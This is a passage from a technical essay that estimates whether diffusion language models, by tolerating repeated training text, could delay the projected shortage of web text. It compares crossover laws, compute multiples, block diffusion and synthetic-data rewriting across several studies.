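The dataset in the last row is roughly the size of the usable part of the indexed web. Its crossover compute is a million times the estimated training compute of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and 10,000 times that of the run that would exhaust the usable stock of text (5 × 10²⁸). It is also about 5,000 times the compute of the largest run that Epoch AI expects in 2030. Even with 15 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek used for V3, reaching the crossover would require more than 80 times the compute of that 2030 run.

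The lower rows are extrapolations. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the law to datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens and name this narrow range as a limitation. Fifteen trillion tokens is five orders of magnitude above that range and 100 trillion is six, so a small error in the exponent would change the crossover greatly. If the true exponent were 2, the crossover for 100 trillion tokens would be 11 times lower, at 4.7 × 10³¹ FLOP. An exponent of 1.5 would lower it to the compute of the run at the data wall.

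The best diffusion model on 100 million tokens had about four parameters for every unique token. At the same ratio, the model in the last row, with 100 trillion tokens, would have about 410 trillion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and would train for about 2,100 epochs. Developers of large models instead use many more tokens than parameters. The law therefore extrapolates from a comparison of models that were very large for their text to a scale where nobody builds such models.

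Prabhudesai and colleagues used the law slightly outside its range to set the compute budget for their diffusion model on 500 million tokens. The model had used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule when they stopped training it, a little over half of the 1.6 × 10²¹ that the law gives. It was already ahead on seven of the nine tests. This roughly agrees with the law, although the law describes loss rather than test scores.

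### Longer runs cross over sooner than the law predicts

The experiments of Ni and colleagues are a better test because they used up to 100 times as much text as the law was based on. In each run below, the diffusion model had overtaken the autoregressive one by the end of training. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule.

| Text | Unique tokens | Parameters | Compute used (FLOP) | Crossover according to the law (FLOP) | Law divided by compute used |
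|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.5 billion | 1 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3 |
| Web pages | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² | 30 |
| Python code | 10 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 70 |

On 0.5 billion tokens, diffusion took the lead well before the end of training, so the true discrepancy is larger than 3. The factor of 30 is more accurate because 1.5 billion tokens was about the largest dataset on which diffusion could catch up within the budget. On code, the factor of 70 matches the late crossover on the HumanEval programming problems. The crossover on MBPP came much earlier and would give a larger factor.

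The law and these runs measure different things, which may explain much of the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared losses, and the diffusion loss is an upper bound, so the measured crossover comes later than the true one. Ni and colleagues compared test scores, which could move the crossover in either direction, because autoregressive models can keep improving on tests after their loss starts to rise. The type of text may also matter. Ni and colleagues argue that source code depends less on left-to-right order than ordinary prose does, which would favor a model that learns to predict in any order.

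Model size is probably the most important difference. The law compares the best models of each kind that can be trained with a given amount of compute, but Ni and colleagues gave both models 1.7 billion parameters. With the same 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, a developer could have trained an autoregressive model with 17 billion parameters for 15 epochs instead of one with 1.7 billion for 150. The larger model would probably have been better, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that the best autoregressive models on repeated text are many times the compute-optimal size. A larger diffusion model might have been better too, but the run doesn't show that diffusion beats the best autoregressive model that can be trained with this much compute.

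Stronger weight decay in the autoregressive models, however, raises the crossover compute. When Xu and colleagues tuned these models on 100 million tokens, their largest diffusion model trained for up to 500 epochs, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is four times the compute at which the law predicts a crossover, but the diffusion model's reported loss was still slightly higher than the autoregressive one. The law may therefore overestimate the compute diffusion needs on larger datasets and underestimate what it needs to beat a well-tuned autoregressive model.

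The table shows how the web-scale figures would change if the 70-fold discount were real and applied at every scale. The last column uses a simpler extrapolation from the code run. Model size grows in proportion to the text and the number of epochs stays at 150, so compute grows with the square of the text.

| Unique tokens | Crossover law (FLOP) | Law with a 70-fold discount (FLOP) | Code run enlarged in proportion (FLOP) |
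|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 15 trillion | 8.4 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 trillion | 5.2 × 10³² | 7.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |

With the discount, a trillion tokens would take less compute than Grok 4 did. Usable Chinese web text is close to that size, at an estimated 1.3 trillion tokens, so diffusion might be worthwhile first for languages or subjects with limited text. Fifteen trillion tokens would take about as much compute as the largest run expected in 2030. The whole usable web would still take 30 to 150 times the compute of the run at the data wall.

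A rough estimate by Ni and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though not independently, since it comes from the same group and similar experiments. They judged from preliminary experiments that diffusion needs at least 100 times as much training compute as autoregression to reach its best performance, depending on model size and the amount of text. For the run at the data wall, this would mean at least 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

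### The compute multiple on fresh text

Diffusion models are late to overtake autoregressive models partly because they start so far behind. The compute multiple measures this initial gap. It is how many times more training compute a diffusion model needs to reach the same loss as an autoregressive model when neither has to train on repeated text.

Early estimates of the extra compute diffusion needs were high. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) reports that continuous diffusion needs 64 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Continuous diffusion adds noise to numerical representations of words instead of hiding the words. The familiar figure of 16 for masked diffusion comes from *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, by Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They trained models of different sizes at several compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸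 and 10²⁰ FLOP and recorded the lowest loss at each budget. Their dataset had 627 billion tokens, so no model had to repeat text. As compute increased, loss fell at about the same rate for both kinds of model, but diffusion consistently needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Nie and colleagues also found that the best diffusion model at a given compute budget is about half the size of the best autoregressive one, and so trains on about twice as much text. If diffusion needs 16 times the compute to match an autoregressive model, that implies fourfold increases in both model size and text. Together, these figures mean that a diffusion model would need about twice the parameters and eight times the text to match an autoregressive model when each text is used only once. Diffusion would therefore make the shortage of text arrive sooner if trained only on fresh text, and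 only its tolerance for repetition could reverse this.

In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) reproduced the multiple of 16 and lowered it to 14 by dropping the 1/r weight from the training loss. That weight becomes extremely large when the program hides very few tokens, which makes training noisy. They still used the weight when measuring the final loss.

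Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough revision in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models on the same text collection and within the same range of budgets as Nie and colleagues. Their ordinary masked diffusion model had a multiple of 17.8 when scored with the usual upper bound. Scoring the same models with the exact method of Turok and colleagues lowered the multiple to 12.8, still above Turok and colleagues' own estimate of nine. The result also depends somewhat on how the curves are read, since Wang and colleagues got 10.5 when they extended the diffusion curve beyond the budgets they had tested.

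The remaining reductions come from changing the model. One change is block diffusion, the left-to-right design that Ivanov and colleagues tested, which uses diffusion only within short blocks. The usual version runs an intact copy and a partly hidden copy of the text through the same network, which roughly doubles the cost of a training step. An encoder–decoder avoids this by giving the intact text to one part of the network and the hidden tokens to the other. These are the multiples at 10²⁰ FLOP:

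| Block size | Single network, upper bound | Single network, exact | Encoder–decoder, upper bound | Encoder–decoder, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 17.8 | 12.8 | – | – |
| 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 tokens | 13.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 tokens | 10.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 tokens | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

To test whether the handicap shrinks with scale, Wang and colleagues trained autoregressive models and two encoder–decoder designs at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three times their largest regular budget. The difference in loss was 0.262 nats for blocks of 16, where they had predicted 0.257, and 0.297 for blocks of 32, where they had predicted 0.294. The handicap therefore did not shrink, at least over this short range. Frontier runs use more than a million times as much compute, so the multiple could be quite different there. Wang and colleagues also used one learning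 rate and one random seed for all their models, and better settings might change some of the multiples.

One comparison that used more compute had a similar result. Sahoo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 2.1 trillion tokens of general text and mathematics. The autoregressive model answered 72.7% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for the masked diffusion model. The autoregressive model also scored higher on the other five tests of this kind. These models were the same size as the code models of Ni and colleagues and used slightly more compute, but they had up to 200 times as much distinct text. Extra compute alone did not let diffusion catch up when text was plentiful.

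### Small blocks and repeated text

If a multiple of 3 carried over fully to repeated text, the crossover would take about a sixth of the compute it takes with a multiple of 17.8. Combined with the 70-fold reduction, this would lower the figure for 15 trillion tokens to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which developers could reach before 2030. For 100 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still about 25 times the compute of the run at the data wall. But the two reductions may overlap, and small blocks may also weaken diffusion's advantage when text is scarce.

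With a block size of one, block diffusion is autoregression, since the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. With small blocks, it is still close to autoregression. For example, blocks of three words split the sentence "The ferry left before the storm" into "The ferry left" and "before the storm". Whenever the model has to restore "before", it has "The ferry left" intact as context, whereas ordinary masked diffusion might have hidden any of those words too. A block model can therefore memorize which word follows a given beginning, much as an autoregressive model does.

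Small blocks also allow fewer patterns of hidden tokens. When a model predicts one token in a block of four, the other three can be visible or hidden in only eight combinations. If the hiding rate is random, each combination would occur between 3 and 20 times on average over 100 epochs. A block of 32 has about two billion combinations for each token, so exact repeats would be rare, but the earlier blocks would still be fully visible every time.

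Block diffusion should keep less of diffusion's tolerance for repeated text than whole-sequence diffusion does, but how much less depends on where that tolerance comes from. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the hidden tokens, and block diffusion hides far less of the context. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the variety of token orders, and a block model varies the order only among neighboring tokens. On either explanation, a block of 32 tokens should keep more of the benefit than a block of four.

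No published experiment appears to have compared block sizes on heavily repeated text. Wang and colleagues did not need to repeat their text, and Prabhudesai and colleagues note that earlier work on such hybrids did not measure their data efficiency. This matters because the experiments that found an advantage on repeated text used whole-sequence diffusion, while, according to Wang and colleagues, nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, typically of 4 to 32 tokens.

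The nearest evidence comes from *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), which trains a single model partly on predicting the next token (autoregression) and partly on restoring hidden ones (diffusion), rather than combining the two in blocks. On heavily repeated text, more than 32 autoregressive passes led to overfitting and fewer than 8 left the model undertrained, however the remaining passes were used. A model trained on its text 128 times should therefore spend between a sixteenth and a quarter of its training on autoregression. Diffusion did not protect the model against too many autoregressive passes. If the same holds when the two are combined in blocks, a model with very small blocks would have much of autoregression's limit on repetition. A developer therefore can't assume that one model would have both the low multiple of 3 and the high repetition constant of 494.

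### Replacing tokens instead of hiding them

Changing the kind of noise might also reduce the demand for text. In uniform diffusion, the training program replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of hiding them. The model must also identify which tokens are wrong, so the task is harder and takes more capacity to learn.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, compared masked, uniform and mixed noise in 510 training runs, with models of 25 to 570 million parameters. They tuned the batch size and learning rate, which Nie and colleagues had kept fixed. For the same compute, the best uniform diffusion models had more parameters and read less text than the best masked ones. The difference should widen with scale: according to the fitted exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the best amount of text about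 17-fold for uniform diffusion and 20-fold for masked diffusion. The compute-optimal rule for autoregression gives 32-fold.

These exponents are uncertain. The 95% ranges for the growth of model size under the two kinds of noise overlap, so the difference between 17 and 20 may be due to chance. Findings on masked diffusion are also inconsistent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* finds that model size and text should grow almost equally, as they do for autoregression, and that diffusion calls for two to five times as much text as autoregression at the same compute. Its exponent implies that text should grow 29-fold for every thousandfold increase in compute. Von Rütte and colleagues suggest that differences in training data and settings may explain such disagreements.

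Uniform diffusion also starts at a larger disadvantage than masked diffusion. Sahoo and colleagues measured a compute multiple of 23, although they caution that likelihood bounds are not comparable between different kinds of diffusion. The gap between uniform and masked diffusion seems to shrink as compute grows. von Rütte and colleagues found that uniform diffusion's loss was 3.2% higher at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.7% higher at 10²¹. If the gap kept closing at this rate, it would disappear at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute of current frontier runs. They also trained a 10-billion-parameter uniform diffusion model on 10²² FLOP, and its loss was close to their prediction. Its results appeared to match the trend of DeepSeek's autoregressive models, but the two are not directly comparable because the text was scored differently.

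None of these models finished a full pass over its text, so their results concern how much fresh text a model should read. Rereading could have a quite different effect. Chen and colleagues found that replacing tokens with random ones helped a small autoregressive model on repeated text more than hiding them did, so uniform diffusion might tolerate repetition well. Testing this would require repeating Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments with uniform noise.

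### What the compute at the data wall would buy

We can judge diffusion at the data wall without relying on the crossover law. With 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an autoregressive developer would train a 20-trillion-parameter model for four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, these four passes are worth as much as 3.7 passes over fresh text, so repetition loses very little that diffusion could recover.

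For the same compute, the optimal diffusion model under the formulas in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* has about 12 trillion parameters and trains on 680 trillion tokens, or seven passes over the data. Those passes would be almost as good as fresh text. But if diffusion needs 12.8 times as much compute as autoregressive training to perform equally well, the model would only match an autoregressive one trained with 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A compute-optimal autoregressive run of that size needs about 114 trillion tokens, little more than one pass. Even if diffusion needs only 3 times as much compute, the model would only match an autoregressive run of about two and a half passes, and this assumes that small blocks do no harm.

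Overtraining strengthens the case for diffusion somewhat. A developer who used five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter would make about nine autoregressive passes over the text with the same compute, which would be about as useful as training on seven times as much text without repetition. The loss to repetition would be about a fifth, far too small to offset the multiple of 3. This assumes that the multiple measured at around 10²⁰ FLOP also holds at 5 × 10²⁸, which nobody has tested.

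Diffusion could recover much more if developers had enough compute to train autoregressive models on the web until more training stopped helping. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating data stopped helping at around 40 epochs in their experiments. Forty passes over 100 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times the run at the data wall. This is similar to the crossover estimates based on the code run.

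Overfitting would not be the main obstacle to a diffusion run on that scale. From 21,345 training runs, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* derives this rule for when it starts:

epochs ∝ U^0.39 / N^0.55

By this rule, a model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion unique tokens for about 1,100 epochs before overfitting. The rule has a mixed record on other groups' results. For 664 million parameters and 100 million tokens, it gives 134 epochs, close to the 141 that Xu and colleagues observed with ordinary weight decay. For Prabhudesai and colleagues' best diffusion model, it gives about 175 epochs, but that model was still improving at 500. If the rule holds at web scale, a diffusion model with 12 trillion parameters could train on 100 trillion tokens for about 130 epochs before overfitting. That would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, about 20 times the compute of the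 run at the data wall.

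## By how many years could the projected date move?

No published projection of the text shortage appears to account for diffusion. In the 2022 version of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed no major innovations in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic. Their revision discusses data efficiency but leaves it out of the calculations. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold a year, but they don't know how much of that progress comes from using less text. Informal forecasts on LessWrong, an online forum, allow for repeated text but not for diffusion. The delays below are therefore original calculations that combine the forecast's growth rates with the data multipliers from the experiments.

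### From a data multiplier to a delay

Let D₀ be the size of the largest training sets today, g the factor by which they grow each year, and S the usable stock of text. After t years, the largest training set has D₀ × gᵗ tokens. It equals the stock when

t = ln(S / D₀) / ln g

A method with a data multiplier of m makes the same text worth m times as much. Replacing S with m × S moves the date back by

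delay = ln m / ln g

Errors in the estimated size of the text stock or of today's training sets do not affect the delay, because both sizes cancel out of the calculation. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, tripling the value of text delays the shortage by ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.25 years. During that time, developers could keep getting the improvement that larger training sets would have brought. If the web also grew 10% a year, the delay would be 1.4 years.

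The formula agrees fairly well with two results of the full simulation. Fivefold overtraining moves the projected date a year earlier in the simulation and 0.9 years earlier in the formula. Adding private text, which would raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, delays the date by about a year and a half in the simulation. The formula gives a delay of 1.25 years if the indexed web holds one quadrillion tokens and 2 years if it holds 510 trillion.

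### Five scenarios

The table applies the formula to five multipliers, at 2.4-fold annual growth in demand.

| Multiplier | Delay (years) | Study and result | Baseline | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | Xu and colleagues: masked inputs in autoregressive training | Autoregression with strong weight decay | Pessimistic: tests only one ingredient of diffusion |
| 3 | 1.25 | Ni and colleagues: diffusion on 0.5 billion tokens matches autoregression on 1.5 billion | Autoregression with a weight decay of 0.1 | Optimistic: poorly tuned baseline |
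| 5.17 | 1.9 | Kim and colleagues: strong weight decay and ensembles, without diffusion | Autoregression with ordinary weight decay | Optimistic: assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models |
| 20 | 3.4 | Prabhudesai and colleagues: 100 useful epochs of diffusion | The forecast's repetition factor of 5 | Optimistic: values a diffusion pass as highly as an autoregressive one |
| 99 | 5.2 | Prabhudesai and colleagues: fitted ceiling of 495 times the unique text | The forecast's repetition factor of 5 | Optimistic: assumes unlimited passes without overfitting |

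Some of these biases partly offset each other. The weak baseline behind the threefold figure exaggerates the diffusion model's advantage, but that model was still improving when training ended. Kim and colleagues' figure falls to 3.75 without extrapolation, which shortens the delay to 1.5 years.

The figures of 20 and 99 have the weakest support because they don't account for how little a diffusion model learns from each fresh token. If it needs four fresh tokens to learn what an autoregressive model learns from one, the multiplier of 20 falls to about 4.5 and the delay to 1.7 years. If it needs eight, the delay is 0.9 years. The ceiling is even less realistic, since Ni reports that diffusion models also overfit after enough epochs.

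The measured losses give a much lower figure. In the same experiments that produced the ceiling of 495, diffusion's advantage over the best autoregressive model was equivalent to having only about 1.6 times as much text, which would move the date by about half a year. Increasing the number of useful epochs does not save text in the same proportion. Chen and colleagues found the same with autoregressive models. Their best combination of changes more than quadrupled the number of useful epochs, but judging by Muennighoff and colleagues' results, the improvement in loss was equivalent to having only about twice as much text.

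### Would a multiplier keep its size?

Every delay in the table assumes that a multiplier from experiments on at most a few billion tokens would hold for the 100 trillion or so usable tokens on the web. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which it would. For each training method, they fitted the lowest achievable loss on U unique tokens with a formula of this shape:

L = A / U^α + E

If two methods have the same α and E, the multiplier is (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) for any amount of text, where A₁ belongs to the baseline and A₂ to the better method. The fitted values of α were between 0.23 and 0.24, and those of E were between 1.89 and 1.96. Kim and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that their gains would persist.

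Even these small differences matter when the dataset grows 500,000-fold, from 200 million tokens to 100 trillion. Suppose E is the same for both methods, but α is 0.24 for the baseline and 0.23 for the better method. A multiplier of 5.17 would then shrink to 3.0, giving a delay of 1.25 years. With the exponents reversed, it would grow to 9.1, giving a delay of 2.5 years. Differences in E could matter even more. At 100 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that extra text could reduce the loss by less than 0.1 nats, which is about as large as the spread in the estimates of E. The small experiments therefore can't determine the multiplier at web scale.

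### Repetition that the forecast already counts

Converting diffusion's 100 useful epochs directly into time gives a delay of 5.3 years. But Villalobos and colleagues already allow for repetition to make text worth up to 5 times as much, which accounts for 1.8 of those years. Only the remaining 3.4 years would be added to their projected date.

Recent measurements suggest that the allowance is about right for autoregressive models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each model with others of the same size that had read only fresh text, and defined the average value of a repeated token as

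η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Here D and U are the total and unique tokens, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss in a single pass. A value of 1 means repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means they are worthless. Chai and Xiong read U_eq directly from measured losses because the effective-data formula can't represent overfitting. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text.

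A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeats fell to one half after about

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where N is the number of parameters. This gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. At R_c epochs, the whole dataset is worth (R_c + 1)/2 times its size, or 3.3 and 5.8 times respectively. The middle of the forecast's range for the repetition factor is about 4. Replacing it with 3.3 brings the wall forward by about three months, and replacing it with 5.8 delays it by five.

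Chai and Xiong predict that the best autoregressive model for 500 million unique tokens has 164 million parameters and trains for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, adding more parameters or epochs would raise the loss. They used a single training recipe, so with stronger weight decay, a larger model or more epochs might still help.

The amount of repetition developers use is also close to the allowance. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the developers of the open model OLMo 3 cap repetition at 4 to 7 passes, and Microsoft reported gains for Phi-4 from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

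The allowance could still be too low for the web as a whole. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, that larger datasets can be repeated more times before the gains level off. If language models behave the same way, small experiments underestimate how many times developers could reuse the web. But autoregressive models would benefit too. If their repetition factor were 10 instead of 5, the projected date would be 0.8 years later without a change of training objective, and diffusion's 100 epochs would add 2.6 years instead of 3.4.

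### Gains that do not require diffusion

Better training of autoregressive models could also postpone the shortage. Strong weight decay alone, with Kim and colleagues' multiplier of 2.09, would delay it by 0.8 years. Adding ensembles would raise the delay to 1.5 years, slightly more than the delay from Ni and colleagues' threefold gain with diffusion. Diffusion's effect should therefore be counted only as the delay it adds beyond these methods.

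Dividing the threefold gain by 2.09 leaves a multiplier of 1.4, which would move the projected date by about five months. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different models and baselines, but the direct comparison by Xu and colleagues gives a similar multiplier, between slightly below 1 and roughly 1.5. Diffusion itself would then delay the shortage by between zero and half a year, though better tuning of diffusion could lengthen the delay.

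### What the extra compute costs in time

A diffusion model also needs more compute to reach a given level of performance. If it needs x times as much, and the compute available to developers grows c-fold a year, its developer falls behind by

lag = ln x / ln c

With fivefold annual growth, a compute multiple of 3 means a lag of 0.7 years, and a multiple of 16 means 1.7 years.

Suppose a developer switches to diffusion when human text would otherwise run out, and the switch triples the value of the text. This postpones the shortage by 1.25 years. If diffusion needs 3 times as much compute as autoregressive training to reach the same performance, the developer's model at the new date will be about 0.6 years of progress ahead of the best autoregressive model at the original date. If diffusion needs 16 times as much, the developer's model will still be about half a year behind.

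Under the compute-optimal rule, ln g is half of ln c, so the delay is longer than the lag only if

m² > x

A data multiplier of 3 therefore justifies a compute multiple of up to 9, and a compute multiple of 16 requires a data multiplier above 4. How fast compute grows doesn't affect this condition, because it changes the delay and the lag in the same proportion. The highest data multiplier from the tuned comparison, 1.5, would not make diffusion worthwhile even at a compute multiple of 3.

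These multiples apply to fresh text. For heavily repeated text, Ni and colleagues roughly estimate a multiple of at least 100, which would mean a lag of at least 2.9 years, and the data multiplier would have to exceed 10.

### If demand for text grows more slowly

Any given multiplier delays the shortage longer if demand for text grows more slowly, and there are reasons to expect growth below 2.4-fold a year. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year, which implies that demand for text doubles each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in sales of AI computing power at about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, demand for text would grow 1.58-fold a year.

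| Data multiplier | 1.58-fold growth in demand | 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.6 years | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 5.17 | 3.6 years | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.5 years | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 99 | 10.0 years | 6.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

The projected date also depends on when growth in compute slows. In the compute-based half of the forecast, growth slows after about 2030, and Vladimir_Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects a slowdown at about the same time. He argues that funding can't sustain the current growth in compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, he estimates, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute.

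Slower growth in demand from 2030 would lengthen the delay only if the gain were large. If text would otherwise run out in early 2028 and demand grows 2.4-fold a year until 2030, a threefold gain would be used up in 2029. A 20-fold gain would last past 2030. If demand then grew 1.58-fold a year, the delay would be 4.9 years instead of 3.4. For a 99-fold gain, it would be 8.4 years instead of 5.2.

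If a multiplier makes the stock of text effectively 20 times larger, training on all of it takes 400 times as much compute under the compute-optimal rule, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If developers can't afford such a run, compute will limit them before text does, and a higher multiplier won't help.

Growth might also slow sooner. If the largest run in 2030 needs only the 580 trillion tokens that Epoch AI's compute forecast implies, or 1.45 times the usable stock, a data multiplier of 1.5 would make the stock last until then.

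### If developers train on far more text per parameter

Overtraining has the opposite effect. Overtraining by a factor of k raises the demand for text √k-fold, so the net change in the date is

(ln m − ½ ln k) / ln g

A threefold gain would delay the shortage by 1.25 years. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would cut that delay to 0.3 years, and a factor of 9 would cancel it. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* claims that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times. At a factor of 100, the shortage would come 2.6 years earlier than under compute-optimal training, and a threefold gain would offset less than half of that.

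Mixture-of-experts models may need more text even when developers are not trying to reduce the compute used to run them. *Slowdown After 2028* considers a hypothetical 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov estimates that it would need about 280 trillion tokens if it activated one eighth of its parameters for each token, and 400 trillion if it activated one thirty-second. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would need only 115 trillion. The larger requirements would make the projected date 1.0 and 1.4 years earlier, respectively. In a related projection, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a 2028 model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 4.5 times as much text as it has. If each token were worth three times as much, the model would still need 1.5 times as much text as it has.

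Some of this extra demand would be easier to meet by repeating data. According to Chai and Xiong's formula, going from 20 to 100 tokens per parameter raises R_c from 5.5 epochs to 8.2, and the value of a dataset repeated that many times from 3.3 times its size to 4.6. This recovers about 0.4 of the 0.9 years lost to fivefold overtraining, and it works for autoregressive models.

Developers could also filter less strictly. *pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that training on a larger dataset of lower average quality works better than training for dozens of epochs on a small, heavily filtered one. Doubling the usable share of web text would delay the shortage by 0.8 years, longer than diffusion appears to delay it compared with well-tuned autoregression.

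### Compared with the uncertainty in the forecast

In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues describe the range of 2026 to 2032 as an 80% confidence interval. At 2.4-fold annual growth, those six years correspond to about a 190-fold range in the ratio of supply to demand. A threefold gain would move the median from 2028 to 2029 and the interval to roughly 2027 to 2033, so most of the new interval would overlap the old one.

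The delay of up to half a year from diffusion alone is less than a tenth of the interval's width. A 50% error in the estimated number of web pages would move the date just as far, and that estimate is uncertain by much more than 50%. Comparing the actual date with the forecast therefore couldn't confirm that diffusion had delayed the shortage by a few months. Delays of 3.4 or 5.2 years would be large even compared with the interval, but they depend on the two least reliable multipliers.

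### One improvement or a series of improvements

Switching to diffusion would increase the value of text once, while demand would keep growing by a factor of 2.4 every year. A threefold gain would therefore delay the shortage by about 1.25 years. Delaying it by ten years would require a gain of 2.4¹⁰, or about 6,300-fold.

Data efficiency that kept improving would have a different effect. If the value of the same text rose h-fold every year, the time until the wall would be

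t = ln(S / D₀) / (ln g − ln h)

Suppose the shortage is now a year and a half away. If the value of text for training rose by 20% a year, the shortage would instead be 1.9 years away. A 50% annual rise would extend this to 2.8 years, and a doubling every year to 7.2 years. If the value rose 2.4-fold a year or faster, demand would never catch up with supply.

Villalobos and colleagues thought that data efficiency might be improving fast enough to compensate for the shortage. The 2.5-fold annual progress they cite is not strong evidence for this, because it measures savings in compute rather than text. Training sets also grew 2.4-fold a year over the same period. To change the trend, researchers would have to reduce the need for text faster than they have so far.

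Researchers may find further gains in data efficiency once text is scarce enough to make the search worthwhile. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, current forecasts of a shortage use data-efficiency figures from published research that almost always assumed unlimited text, so a few years of deliberate work might produce better methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* suggests that AI systems with superhuman research ability could design a learning algorithm that needs far less data. Nobody has shown that either kind of progress could continue at the necessary rate. To postpone the shortage indefinitely at the current growth in demand, researchers would need another threefold gain about every 15 months.

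## Does synthetic data replace the gain from diffusion or add to it?

Developers who run short of human text can also train on synthetic data, and many already do. If synthetic data and diffusion improve a model in the same way, a developer who uses one gains little by adding the other. If they work in different ways, their data multipliers can be multiplied together, and the delays add. A method that makes a body of text as useful as one 1.5 times the size delays the shortage by about five and a half months, so two independent methods of that strength would delay it by about eleven.

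### Three kinds of synthetic data

Developers produce rewritten text by asking a model for another version of a human-written document, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. They produce newly generated text by giving the model a topic or some related text and asking for an article or textbook chapter that isn't a version of any one human document. A third kind of synthetic data consists of problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks with tests. A program can discard the wrong solutions, so the remaining data can be more accurate than the model's usual output.

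Rewriting does the most to relieve a shortage of general text, because it works on any subject that people have written about. *KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean and English language model, lists 1 trillion tokens of rewritten English web text in a training collection of about 3.5 trillion, but only 25 billion tokens from Cosmopedia, a set of newly generated textbook-style articles. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) helps explain this imbalance. When researchers mixed rewritten text with ordinary web pages, a mixture with about 30% rewritten text gave the lowest loss. For newly generated textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller experiments. It rose with scale but generally stayed below the best share for rewritten text.

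Problems with checkable answers teach narrower skills. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a system that generates practice in using simulated and real software tools and verifies the results. Such data can improve a model's programming, mathematics and tool use, but they contain little of the general knowledge found on web pages. They relieve the shortage of text mainly by giving developers a reason to shift compute from pretraining to post-training.

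### Rewriting compared with rereading

Kimi Team also compared rewriting text with repeating it. They trained an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over it | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4 |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9 |

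In Kimi Team's experiment, a model that read ten rewritten versions of the text once each scored 5.2 points higher on a test of factual recall than one that read the original ten times. Reading a single rewritten version ten times accounted for 3.6 of those points. Varied wording can't explain that part of the gain, because the wording was the same on every pass. Perhaps the rewritten text was clearer, or the model that rewrote it added something. Only the other 1.6 points came from changing the wording between passes, which most resembles random masking. Kimi Team used only this one test and reported no margin of error. For the final model, they rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

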